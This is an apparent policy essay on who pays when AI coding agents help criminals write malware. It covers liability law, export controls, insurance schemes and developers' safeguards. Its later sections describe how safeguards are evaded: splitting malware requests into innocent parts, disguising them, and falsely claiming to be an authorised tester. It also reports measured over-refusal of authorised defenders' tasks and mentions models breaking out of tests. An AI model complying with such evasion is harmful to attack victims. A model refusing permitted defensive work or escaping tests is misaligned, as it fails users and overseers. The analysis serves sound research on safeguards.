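Under the CFAA, the hospital would probably lose, because nobody at the insurer intended the break-in. To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that a careful insurer would have restricted the agent or watched it more closely. Under full operator liability, the hospital would need to prove only that the insurer's agent caused the damage while working on the insurer's task, and it could recover the whole $50 million. If the insurer paid $3 million a year for the agent and its contract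 capped the seller's liability at one year's fees, the insurer would bear at least $47 million of the loss.

Liability gives the insurer a strong incentive to limit what its agents can do. The incentive is much weaker for a two-person company with $50,000 in the bank, which could do the same damage with the same agent and would go bankrupt if held liable. Requiring such operators to carry insurance would give victims someone to collect from.

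## Safety rules, safe harbours and insurance instead of lawsuits

The government can also decide before any attack what companies must do and who will compensate the victims, for example by making insurance compulsory. A regulator might require every developer to test whether its agent can write malware, and fine those that don't, even if their agents have never harmed anyone.

Supporters point out that a lawsuit starts only after the damage. A court can make a developer pay for shutting down a hospital, but by then patients have already gone without care. The damage from one attack can also exceed everything the defendant owns. The NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. A product company with $2 million in assets loses everything whether the judgment is for $2 million or $10 billion, so the prospect of a larger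 judgment doesn't make it more careful. A regulator can act earlier by stopping the company from selling an untested agent.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules work better than lawsuits when the people who cause harm can't pay for it or are hard to catch, and that lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. Both conditions apply to coding agents, which is a good reason not to rely on rules alone.

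Companies also benefit from rules. Under negligence law, a developer may wait years for a jury to decide whether its account reviews were good enough. If a regulation specifies the reviews, the developer can budget for them and investors can judge the risk. But this works only if the regulator can describe the danger in terms that don't also cover ordinary security work. Governments that tried to do this for hacking tools found it very difficult.

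### Export controls on intrusion software

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Each state writes and enforces its own rules, and no member can veto another's exports (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the control list, largely because companies were selling surveillance kits to repressive governments.

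The control defines intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections to extract or alter data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions. It restricts the products used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself, because the drafters wanted researchers to be free to exchange samples. A console for managing thousands of infected computers therefore needs a licence, but the malware on them does not.

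Researchers objected mainly to the word "technology", which covered essentially any program, code or tool connected to intrusion software, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Someone who finds a flaw in a phone usually has to show the manufacturer how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed requiring an export licence for every destination except Canada. Under the proposal, a security company might have needed a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw, or to discuss it with its own foreign engineers. Symantec, FireEye and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were among those that objected.

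In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the US government would not enact the controls for the time being, according to Hall's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (2016). The United States then asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to narrow the wording. Any change needs unanimous consent, and that December the members agreed only to minor edits, as SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports. A year later they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), because the old wording could also have hindered people who share the control software of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in order to shut them down.

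In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a much more permissive rule, which took effect in March 2022. It requires a licence for cybersecurity items but adds a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that covers most destinations. An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without the owner's permission. This test, which American officials took more than eight years to reach, is roughly the one the FTC applies to suppliers of dual-use software.

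The rule probably doesn't cover a general coding agent, since nobody specially designed it to produce intrusion software. American export controls also generally exempt software published for anyone to download, including many open-source attack tools. A person who wilfully breaks the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, but a victim can't sue under them.

### The order that switched off two models

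In 2026, the Commerce Department acted much faster against an AI developer. On June 12, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and get access to hacking abilities such as writing working exploit code. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

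Two weeks later the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government ended the controls altogether on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

An order like this can prevent an attack, while a lawsuit can only compensate the victims afterwards. But it also took the models away from hospitals, banks and security testers who had done nothing wrong, and its legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export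 Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and criticised the government for not publishing its reasons. Developers can't prepare for a rule sent in a private letter, so the order gave them none of the certainty that advance rules are supposed to provide.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France took a more cautious approach in 2024, when they started the Pall Mall Process to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools such as NSO's Pegasus. In April 2025, more than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice for governments, covering their own use of such tools and their regulation of the companies that sell them. In 2026, the process turned to guidelines for the industry.

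The process imposes no fines and gives victims no right to sue. A hospital could still cite the industry guidelines in a negligence case as evidence of what a careful seller does. This evidence would be useful against a company selling automated hacking as a service, but much less useful against the developer of a general coding agent, whose business is not intrusion.

### What AI developers have to do

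Laws written for AI developers apply more directly to coding agents, and they mostly regulate how those developers manage risk. The table compares three of these laws with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026.

| Rule | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can a victim sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
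| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and board oversight | None | No |

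The European rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code requires them to assess the risk of offensive hacking. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. None of that money would go to a victim such as a hospital, though a breach of the rules might help an injured patient who sues under the EU's new product liability rules.

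The main duties of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The hospital's $50 million loss is 5 percent of that damage threshold. SB 53 also counts an AI cyberattack towards this risk only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, and most criminals on record have supervised their agents to some degree. A developer could therefore comply with the law without any plan to stop ordinary ransomware.

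New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and amendments have made it more similar to California's law. Only the government can seek penalties under either law, but victims keep their ordinary negligence claims.

The White House Accord addresses the problem more directly. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity risks and make sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways. The accord set no dates at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for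 those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31, 2026, and have no findings a year later without missing a deadline. President Trump described the accord as morally binding, but its signatories face no penalty for ignoring it.

The government's scheme for reviewing models before release is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give officials up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers don't take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. Without the text, a hospital's lawyers can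 hardly argue that a developer fell short of the framework's standard.

### Protection in exchange for compliance

Developers would have more reason to accept strict duties if meeting those duties protected them from liability. Lawyers call this arrangement a safe harbour.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how the model works, how well it performs and how the developer intends it to behave. The protection would not cover recklessness. The bill is based on the idea that the professional is best placed to catch a mistake, which makes sense for a doctor checking a diagnosis. The protection would not apply in the hospital's case, because an extortionist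 is not a licensed professional using the AI to serve a client.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would matter more. The bill would have the state approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify the AI models that met them. Early versions gave certified developers some protection in suits over personal injury and property damage. Supporters expect specialist certifiers to update their standards faster than a legislature could. But a developer that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one. Critics can point to the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis while the sellers paid their fees.

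A victim's chance of compensation depends on how strongly certification protects the developer. Suppose a certified developer's software flagged the hospital's attacker nine times and nobody read the warnings. If certification were a complete defence, the hospital would lose a negligence case it might well have won otherwise. If certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, the hospital could use the nine warnings to rebut it. The presumption seems better for coding agents, because a certifier can inspect a company's procedures without knowing whether its staff will follow them later.

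An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported goes further and would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). A developer could then owe damages for an attack that seriously injured ten patients but not for one that seriously injured a hundred. This is hard to defend unless a public fund pays for the larger disaster.

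### Bessent's case against exemptions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects any exemption from liability. He told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Days later, in an interview that Pringle (2026) describes in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he imagined AI companies announcing a 10 percent chance of human extinction and asking the government to relieve them of liability. He said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and that AI companies can slow down whenever they want.

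The timing of Bessent's testimony helped his argument. In *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, Uren (2026) places the testimony among a series of incidents in which models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI broke out of tests, and interprets Bessent as saying that reasonable controls would have prevented them. A company that could have prevented an intrusion has a weak claim to special protection from lawsuits by the people it harmed.

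But Bessent conflated two requests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that competing companies could agree on safety standards without risking a suit for collusion. Such a waiver could be harmful for other reasons, but a hospital could still sue over ransomware. Bessent's criticism applies much better to the Illinois bill.

His position also assumes that existing law makes the creators liable, which Weil doubts is always true. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally liable. If Weil is right, refusing exemptions won't be enough, because there is often no liability to be exempt from.

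The administration has since moved towards a limited trade of its own. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports. In November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. Protection from regulators would not affect a victim's private claim, so the hospital would lose nothing and might get earlier warning.

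### How insurance could reward safeguards

An insurer that expects to pay for attacks has its own reasons to inspect developers and can charge careless ones more. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, by Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and premiums tied to safety standards and certification.

In the earlier negligence example, reviewing suspicious accounts by hand cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million attack from 15 percent to 5 percent. If the developer is liable for these attacks, the review lowers its insurer's expected yearly payout from $7.5 million to $2.5 million. An insurer that passed on the whole saving would cut the premium by $5 million. The review would then leave the developer $2 million better off, and no court would have to decide whether it was reasonable.

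Cyber insurance gives this idea some support. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began asking customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a manufacturer that had wrongly said it used this protection throughout its systems, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

Insurance for coding agents is harder to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from, and a developer may replace its model before they have gathered more. Insurers also depend on most customers not having losses at the same time, but Weil and colleagues point out that many applications may fail together when they rely on the same model. If 1,000 companies run the same agent and criminals learn how to hijack it, the insurer could receive 1,000 claims in a week.

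### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers have started to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. An operator could buy a policy and then find that it doesn't cover the agent.

Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, including those that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Insurers were worried about claims like that of the drug company Merck, which sought about $1.4 billion under its property insurance after NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of its computers. Merck's insurers relied on an exclusion for warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that it did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian company. The newer exclusions refer to state-backed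 cyberattacks much more explicitly. A company attacked by a Chinese state group using a coding agent might therefore face a dispute over who attacked it before its insurer paid, although a government link alone is usually not enough for the exclusion to apply.

The exclusion that matters most in the hospital's case is for harm that the customer caused on purpose. Liability policies generally don't pay for such harm, and California law forbids insurers to cover wilful acts. Requiring every user of a coding agent to buy an ordinary liability policy would therefore do almost nothing for ransomware victims. Weil and colleagues add that such a requirement would be hard to enforce against people who intend to misuse AI, especially if they run open-weight models.

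Compulsory insurance is much more promising for lawful operators. If a company with $50,000 in the bank had to carry $10 million of insurance before giving an agent access to outside networks, a business that the agent damaged by accident could collect up to $10 million. The premium would also discourage the company from giving the agent unnecessary access.

Motor insurance offers a model for compensating the victims of criminals who use coding agents. In Britain, insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. In 1964 a court held that the bureau had to pay a security guard whom a driver had injured deliberately, because the scheme existed to protect victims. A similar bureau for coding agents could pay a hospital hit by malware even if nobody found the attacker.

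### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act has combined compulsory insurance with a shared fund for American nuclear power since 1957. Congress passed it because private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor and companies would not build without a limit on what they could owe. Today the operator of each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total is

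$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.166 billion) ≈ $16.3 billion.

Above that amount the companies owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider further help. In return, the companies give up most of their defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, and nobody has yet needed the shared layer.

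Suppose six large AI developers copied the scheme, each with $500 million of insurance and a promise of up to $1 billion for the shared layer. One attack could draw on one developer's insurance plus $1 billion from each of the six, for a total of $6.5 billion. That would cover the hospital's losses 130 times over, but it would not cover an attack as costly as NotPetya.

Because each developer would pay for its rivals' failures, it would want them to be careful. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But a cap weakens a developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Reactors are also easier to regulate than coding agents, since each has a licence and a fixed location. Criminals could move to open-weight models whose developers had never joined the fund, and the six companies would reasonably refuse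 to pay for those attacks.

A smaller fund might suit ordinary ransomware better. The United States taxes most vaccines at 75 cents for each disease they prevent and uses the money to compensate people injured by vaccines, without requiring proof of fault. A tax of $1 a year for each of 100 million coding agent subscribers would raise $100 million, enough to compensate the victims of two attacks like the one on the hospital. But a flat tax would charge careful and careless developers the same amount per subscriber, so legislators would have to vary the rate with each company's record.

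### Who would pay the hospital

The hospital would receive nothing from fines imposed on the developer under the safety laws in force in 2026. If California proved one violation of SB 53, the developer would pay the state at most $1 million, and the hospital would still have lost $50 million. A safe harbour that gave a compliant developer a complete defence would also prevent the hospital from recovering damages from that developer in negligence.

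The hospital's cyber insurance is the most likely source of quick payment. If its policy covered up to $20 million, the hospital would bear the other $30 million. The insurer could try to recover its payment from the user, who has $100,000. Everyone who buys cyber insurance would eventually pay for most of that $20 million through higher premiums.

A fund like the nuclear one could pay the full $50 million if its rules covered crimes by users. The developer's insurer would pay first, and the developer would probably pass the cost on to its subscribers. If the user had run an open-weight model whose developer contributed to no fund, the hospital would have only its own $20 million policy unless the government paid the rest.

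## Can a developer keep its agent from writing malware?

The case for making developers pay for carelessness depends on whether some precautions stop a useful share of malware without overburdening honest users. If they do, a jury can compare what a developer did with what it could have done. If they don't, a careful developer's agent will produce the same ransomware as a careless developer's, and carelessness is the wrong test for liability. Supporters of the intent rule would then argue that nobody should pay for harm that was impossible to prevent. Supporters of strict liability would answer that a company that can't control its product should pay for the damage or keep the product off the market.

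The hospital needs to point only to a precaution that would probably have stopped its own attacker, not a perfect one. The safeguards of 2026 have a good chance of stopping him in the version of the case where he openly asked for ransomware, but a much poorer chance in the version where he posed as a tester and asked for it in pieces.

### The same code in a test and an attack

A program that tries thousands of passwords on a bank's login page is a crime unless the bank ordered it as a test. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic calls such work high-risk dual use because the lawful and criminal versions differ only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The model has to rely on what the user tells it about both.

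Malware is even harder to recognize when the user splits the work into separate requests. Backup software searches a disk, encrypts files and copies them to another computer, and ransomware does much the same. A request for any one of these functions gives the model no reason to refuse. Someone has to review the parts together, and even then the difference may be a ransom note that the user writes himself.

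In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge the technical content of a request rather than the user's stated intent. They would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how dangerous and how complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often honest users need it. In their view, bans on whole topics block too many defenders and still fail when users disguise or divide their requests. Their framework should help a developer decide which code to withhold from all users it doesn't know, but it can't show whether a particular user is honest.

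### Removing attack material from training

A developer can try to keep the model from learning how to attack. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model later learned by trial and error. When the company then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, it scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

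According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the previous model scored 33 percent. The new model would have scored 57.5 points higher if Moonshot hadn't cut its hacking skills, and the cut reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason the reduction was small is that finding a flaw to exploit takes most of the same skills as finding one to repair, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming.

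The test was Moonshot's own, and it measured breaking into software rather than writing malware. Ransomware can consist mostly of ordinary programming, so the removal may have done even less to prevent it. Removal also affects everyone equally, so a hospital's security staff lose the same ability as its attackers.

### Training the model to refuse

Large developers also train their models to refuse requests for malware, which works best against people who say what they want. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of prompts that researchers use to measure these refusals. In tests with one of them, MalwareBench (2025), 29 models refused an average of 60.93 percent of 320 requests for malicious code. The average fell to 39.92 percent when the requests were disguised.

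Another 2025 test, MOCHA, split some tasks into innocent-looking parts over several turns of a conversation. Average refusal rates ranged from 13 to 54.5 percent for closed models and from 2.5 to 49 percent for open ones. One open model's refusal rates for split and unsplit tasks differed by 54.1 percentage points.

In JAWS-Bench, also from 2025, putting a model inside a coding agent raised the success rate of attacks about 1.6 times. The seven models tested inside an agent accepted 61 percent of the written attack requests on average, and 27 percent of the attacks ran from start to finish. Young and Moody also report, from unpublished tests of 13 coding models, that the models refused nearly all requests to explain harmful techniques but refused requests to write the matching programs much less often. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

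Young and Moody warn against comparing these figures directly. The 13 sets contain from 100 to 12,662 prompts and differ in how they define malware and count refusals. None reports a standard measure of how consistently its judges labelled the answers. MalwareBench's refusal rate for disguised requests and JAWS-Bench's rate for agents are both about 39 or 40 percent only by coincidence. The models tested are also old now, and several were small.

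The differences between companies may be more useful to a court than the averages. The CySecBench paper, from early 2025, tested one technique for disguising requests on three companies' models. It succeeded 88.4 percent of the time on Gemini, 65.4 percent on ChatGPT and 17.4 percent on Claude. A plaintiff suing over one of the weaker models could point out that a competitor was already selling a model that let through far fewer of these requests.

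Models can also get better at refusing. In the MOCHA study, extra training on disguised and divided requests raised models' refusal rates by up to 32.4 percent on other researchers' tests without making the models worse at programming. Among newer models, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refuses more legitimate ones.

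Progress isn't steady, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, but accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. This makes it more vulnerable to an attacker who poses as a tester.

### Checking requests and answers with classifiers

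Because users can persuade a model to help with things it should refuse, developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor the exchange and block dangerous parts of it. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity work into four groups. They are meant to block everything in the prohibited group, which includes writing, improving or debugging malware. They are also meant to block high-risk dual-use work, such as testing a network by breaking into it. They allow much low-risk dual-use work and are meant not to block ordinary defence. When they block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

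The published results are good. SC Media reports that participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, over an estimated 1,000 hours, and that a private contest drew 2,000 more. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards on many different tasks. Participants in the public contest found two narrow jailbreaks, for simpler tasks with more lawful uses.

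But soon after the launch, an American company reported the bypass that prompted the Commerce Department's June order. Anthropic then added a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The fix suggests that Anthropic can close a known gap within weeks, but the 99 percent figure covers only that technique, not gaps that nobody has reported.

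In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Malware is a harder problem for classifiers than biological weapons because many more legitimate requests resemble it.

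### What defenders lose

A developer can always block more attacks by blocking more requests overall, including harmless ones. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks for this reason a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This mostly hinders customers who are security staff or programmers.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) contains the best measurement of wrongful refusals. It uses 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend live networks against professional attackers. Every prompt came from someone with permission to do the work, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, a figure that includes vague, unhelpful answers.

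| Defenders' task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused prompts to leave the authorisation out, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. The explanation itself seems to have made the models more likely to refuse, perhaps because attackers so often give the same one. People may also explain themselves more when they ask for riskier things, but that would not account for the drop, since the tasks were the same.

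That study tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. Mythos 5.1 seems to err in the other direction by believing too many such claims. Neither tendency solves the problem, because the model cannot check whether the claims are true.

Newer figures suggest that safeguards still reduce performance considerably. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a fairly clean measure of this effect. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed roughly 8 percent of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions, to the weaker model. The testing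 company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch. The consequences of a false alarm range from a minute spent rephrasing to a failed repair during an attack. Campbell and colleagues worry most about defensive agents, which may fail silently when a model refuses to help them.

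### Watching accounts and checking identities

An AI developer can look for malware work split across many requests by reviewing an account over days or weeks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes Anthropic's rule of keeping data from these models for 30 days, partly to catch this kind of abuse. That would have covered the week in which VoidLink's developer went from a plan to a working program. Account review can also reveal repeated attempts. If a classifier stops 99 attempts in 100, a persistent attacker may eventually get through, but by then the account has dozens of warnings.

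Because criminals are rare, even accurate monitoring can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 100 of which make malware, and its monitoring flags 99 percent of the criminals and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 criminals and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flagged account in 100 would belong to a criminal. Suspending all of them automatically would be unacceptable. Having a person spend half an hour on each would take about 5,000 hours, or the yearly work of two or three employees. The reviewer would still have to tell a criminal from a security tester, but the cost of this precaution looks modest for a large developer.

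Developers publish how many accounts they ban, but these counts are poor evidence of how well they prevent misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, which could be nearly all the offenders on its service or a small fraction of them. A higher number next year could mean better detection or more misuse. Some bans also come after the damage is done, for example when a criminal has stolen data from several organisations.

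Checking identities lets a developer relax the other safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's restrictions, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Its Cyber Verification Program had already reduced safeguards for approved organisations on its Opus and Sonnet models. By November, organisations doing useful security work could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company also sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, so the customer benefits from the stronger model but cannot ask it for an attack.

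These programmes come closest to settling what can't be determined from the code, because someone can check who the tester is and who hired them. They suit a security company with a registered office and a list of clients. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a tester in a country Anthropic doesn't know well may have trouble qualifying. Checking the account holder also gives no protection against a criminal who has stolen their API key.

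### Cobalt Strike

Security companies faced this problem before AI developers did. The American company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, which lets a tester imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. Fortra wants it to "differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", and that similarity also makes it attractive to criminals.

Fortra screens every order and trial request. It checks export customers against government lists of prohibited parties and considers where a buyer is and whether the planned use is plausible. It makes the trial version easier to detect, and it marks files produced by the full version to identify the customer.

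Criminals got around the vetting by stealing older versions and removing the copy protection. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. According to Microsoft, the attackers who hit Ireland's health service in 2021 hijacked more than 80 percent of its IT system.

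On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt the servers that ran the illegal copies. Their case relied partly on copyright, since the criminals were using altered versions of both companies' code. They sent notices to hosting companies around the world and seized more than 200 web domains. In 2024, police in several countries joined in and flagged 690 internet addresses, and service providers took down 593 of them (86 percent). By March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Illegal servers in the United States now lasted less than a week on average after detection.

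Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers it linked to offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The security company attributes the drop partly to the fact that it began tracking more tools, and cites leaked source code as one reason Cobalt Strike persists. These figures and Fortra's can both be right, because Recorded Future also counts servers that licensed testers run, and most of the two years Fortra's figures cover came before 2025. But Fortra has an obvious interest in reporting a larger fall.

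Some attackers probably moved to other tools. The share of detections from one of them, RedGuard, rose from about 2 percent to 5 percent in a year. Metasploit, which anyone can download for free, accounted for more than 10 percent.

Fortra's experience is fairly encouraging for hosted coding agents. Vetting apparently kept out enough criminals that they resorted to stolen copies, and sustained effort after the sale reduced those. The developer of a hosted agent never hands over a copy, so it can cut off a customer in seconds, while Fortra needed courts and police in several countries. But the developer would have more trouble finding malware that has left its service, because the agent writes new code for each user. Every illegal copy of Cobalt Strike contains Fortra's code, which makes the copy recognisable and supports a copyright claim.

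### Models that anyone can download

Most of these precautions, including classifiers, account reviews and identity checks, depend on the model running on the developer's own computers, so they stop working when a user downloads the weights and runs it at home. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. Forkast warns in a report on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 that users can strip out safeguards quickly. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own checks, but a criminal can avoid that company.

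Removing attack material from the training data is the only safeguard that lasts after a model's weights are released, and a determined user can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The developer's most important precaution is therefore deciding whether to publish the weights. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. How strict this is depends largely on which models set the limit. If they include hosted models behind classifiers and identity checks, a developer could stay within the limit by publishing a model almost as capable, yet still give criminals an ability they couldn't previously get.

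The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The Decoder quotes the institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer's safeguards on a hosted model may therefore keep a new ability from criminals for only about half a year. Vetted defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws, but the delay helps less against ransomware that relies on stolen passwords and old, unrepaired flaws.

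### Evidence that would settle the question

The most valuable missing figure is the share of real attacks that safeguards miss. Developers could estimate it from attacks that have already been discovered. Security companies and police regularly recover attackers' files, some of which show which model the attacker used. If they passed 100 such cases to the developers, the developers could check how many of the accounts their systems had flagged before any victim lost data, and how many a person had reviewed. If 80 had been flagged but only five reviewed, that would point to carelessness. Only five flags would suggest that the available monitoring can't yet detect disguised attacks, at least at the companies involved.

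Outside testers would also need to try current agents on whole projects, using the same attackers and the same honest security staff for every company's product. Testing each product with several safety margins would show how many more honest tasks are wrongly blocked for each additional attack stopped. Suppose a wider margin stopped 30 more attacks in every 100 and wrongly blocked one more honest task in 1,000. A developer that kept the narrow margin would struggle to justify it. If the wider margin instead blocked one honest task in five, keeping the narrow one would look much more reasonable.

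What attackers do after a refusal also matters. Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations, so many of these attackers could perhaps have managed without the agent. Researchers could follow groups whose accounts a developer has closed and see whether they attack less or soon resume with an open-weight model.

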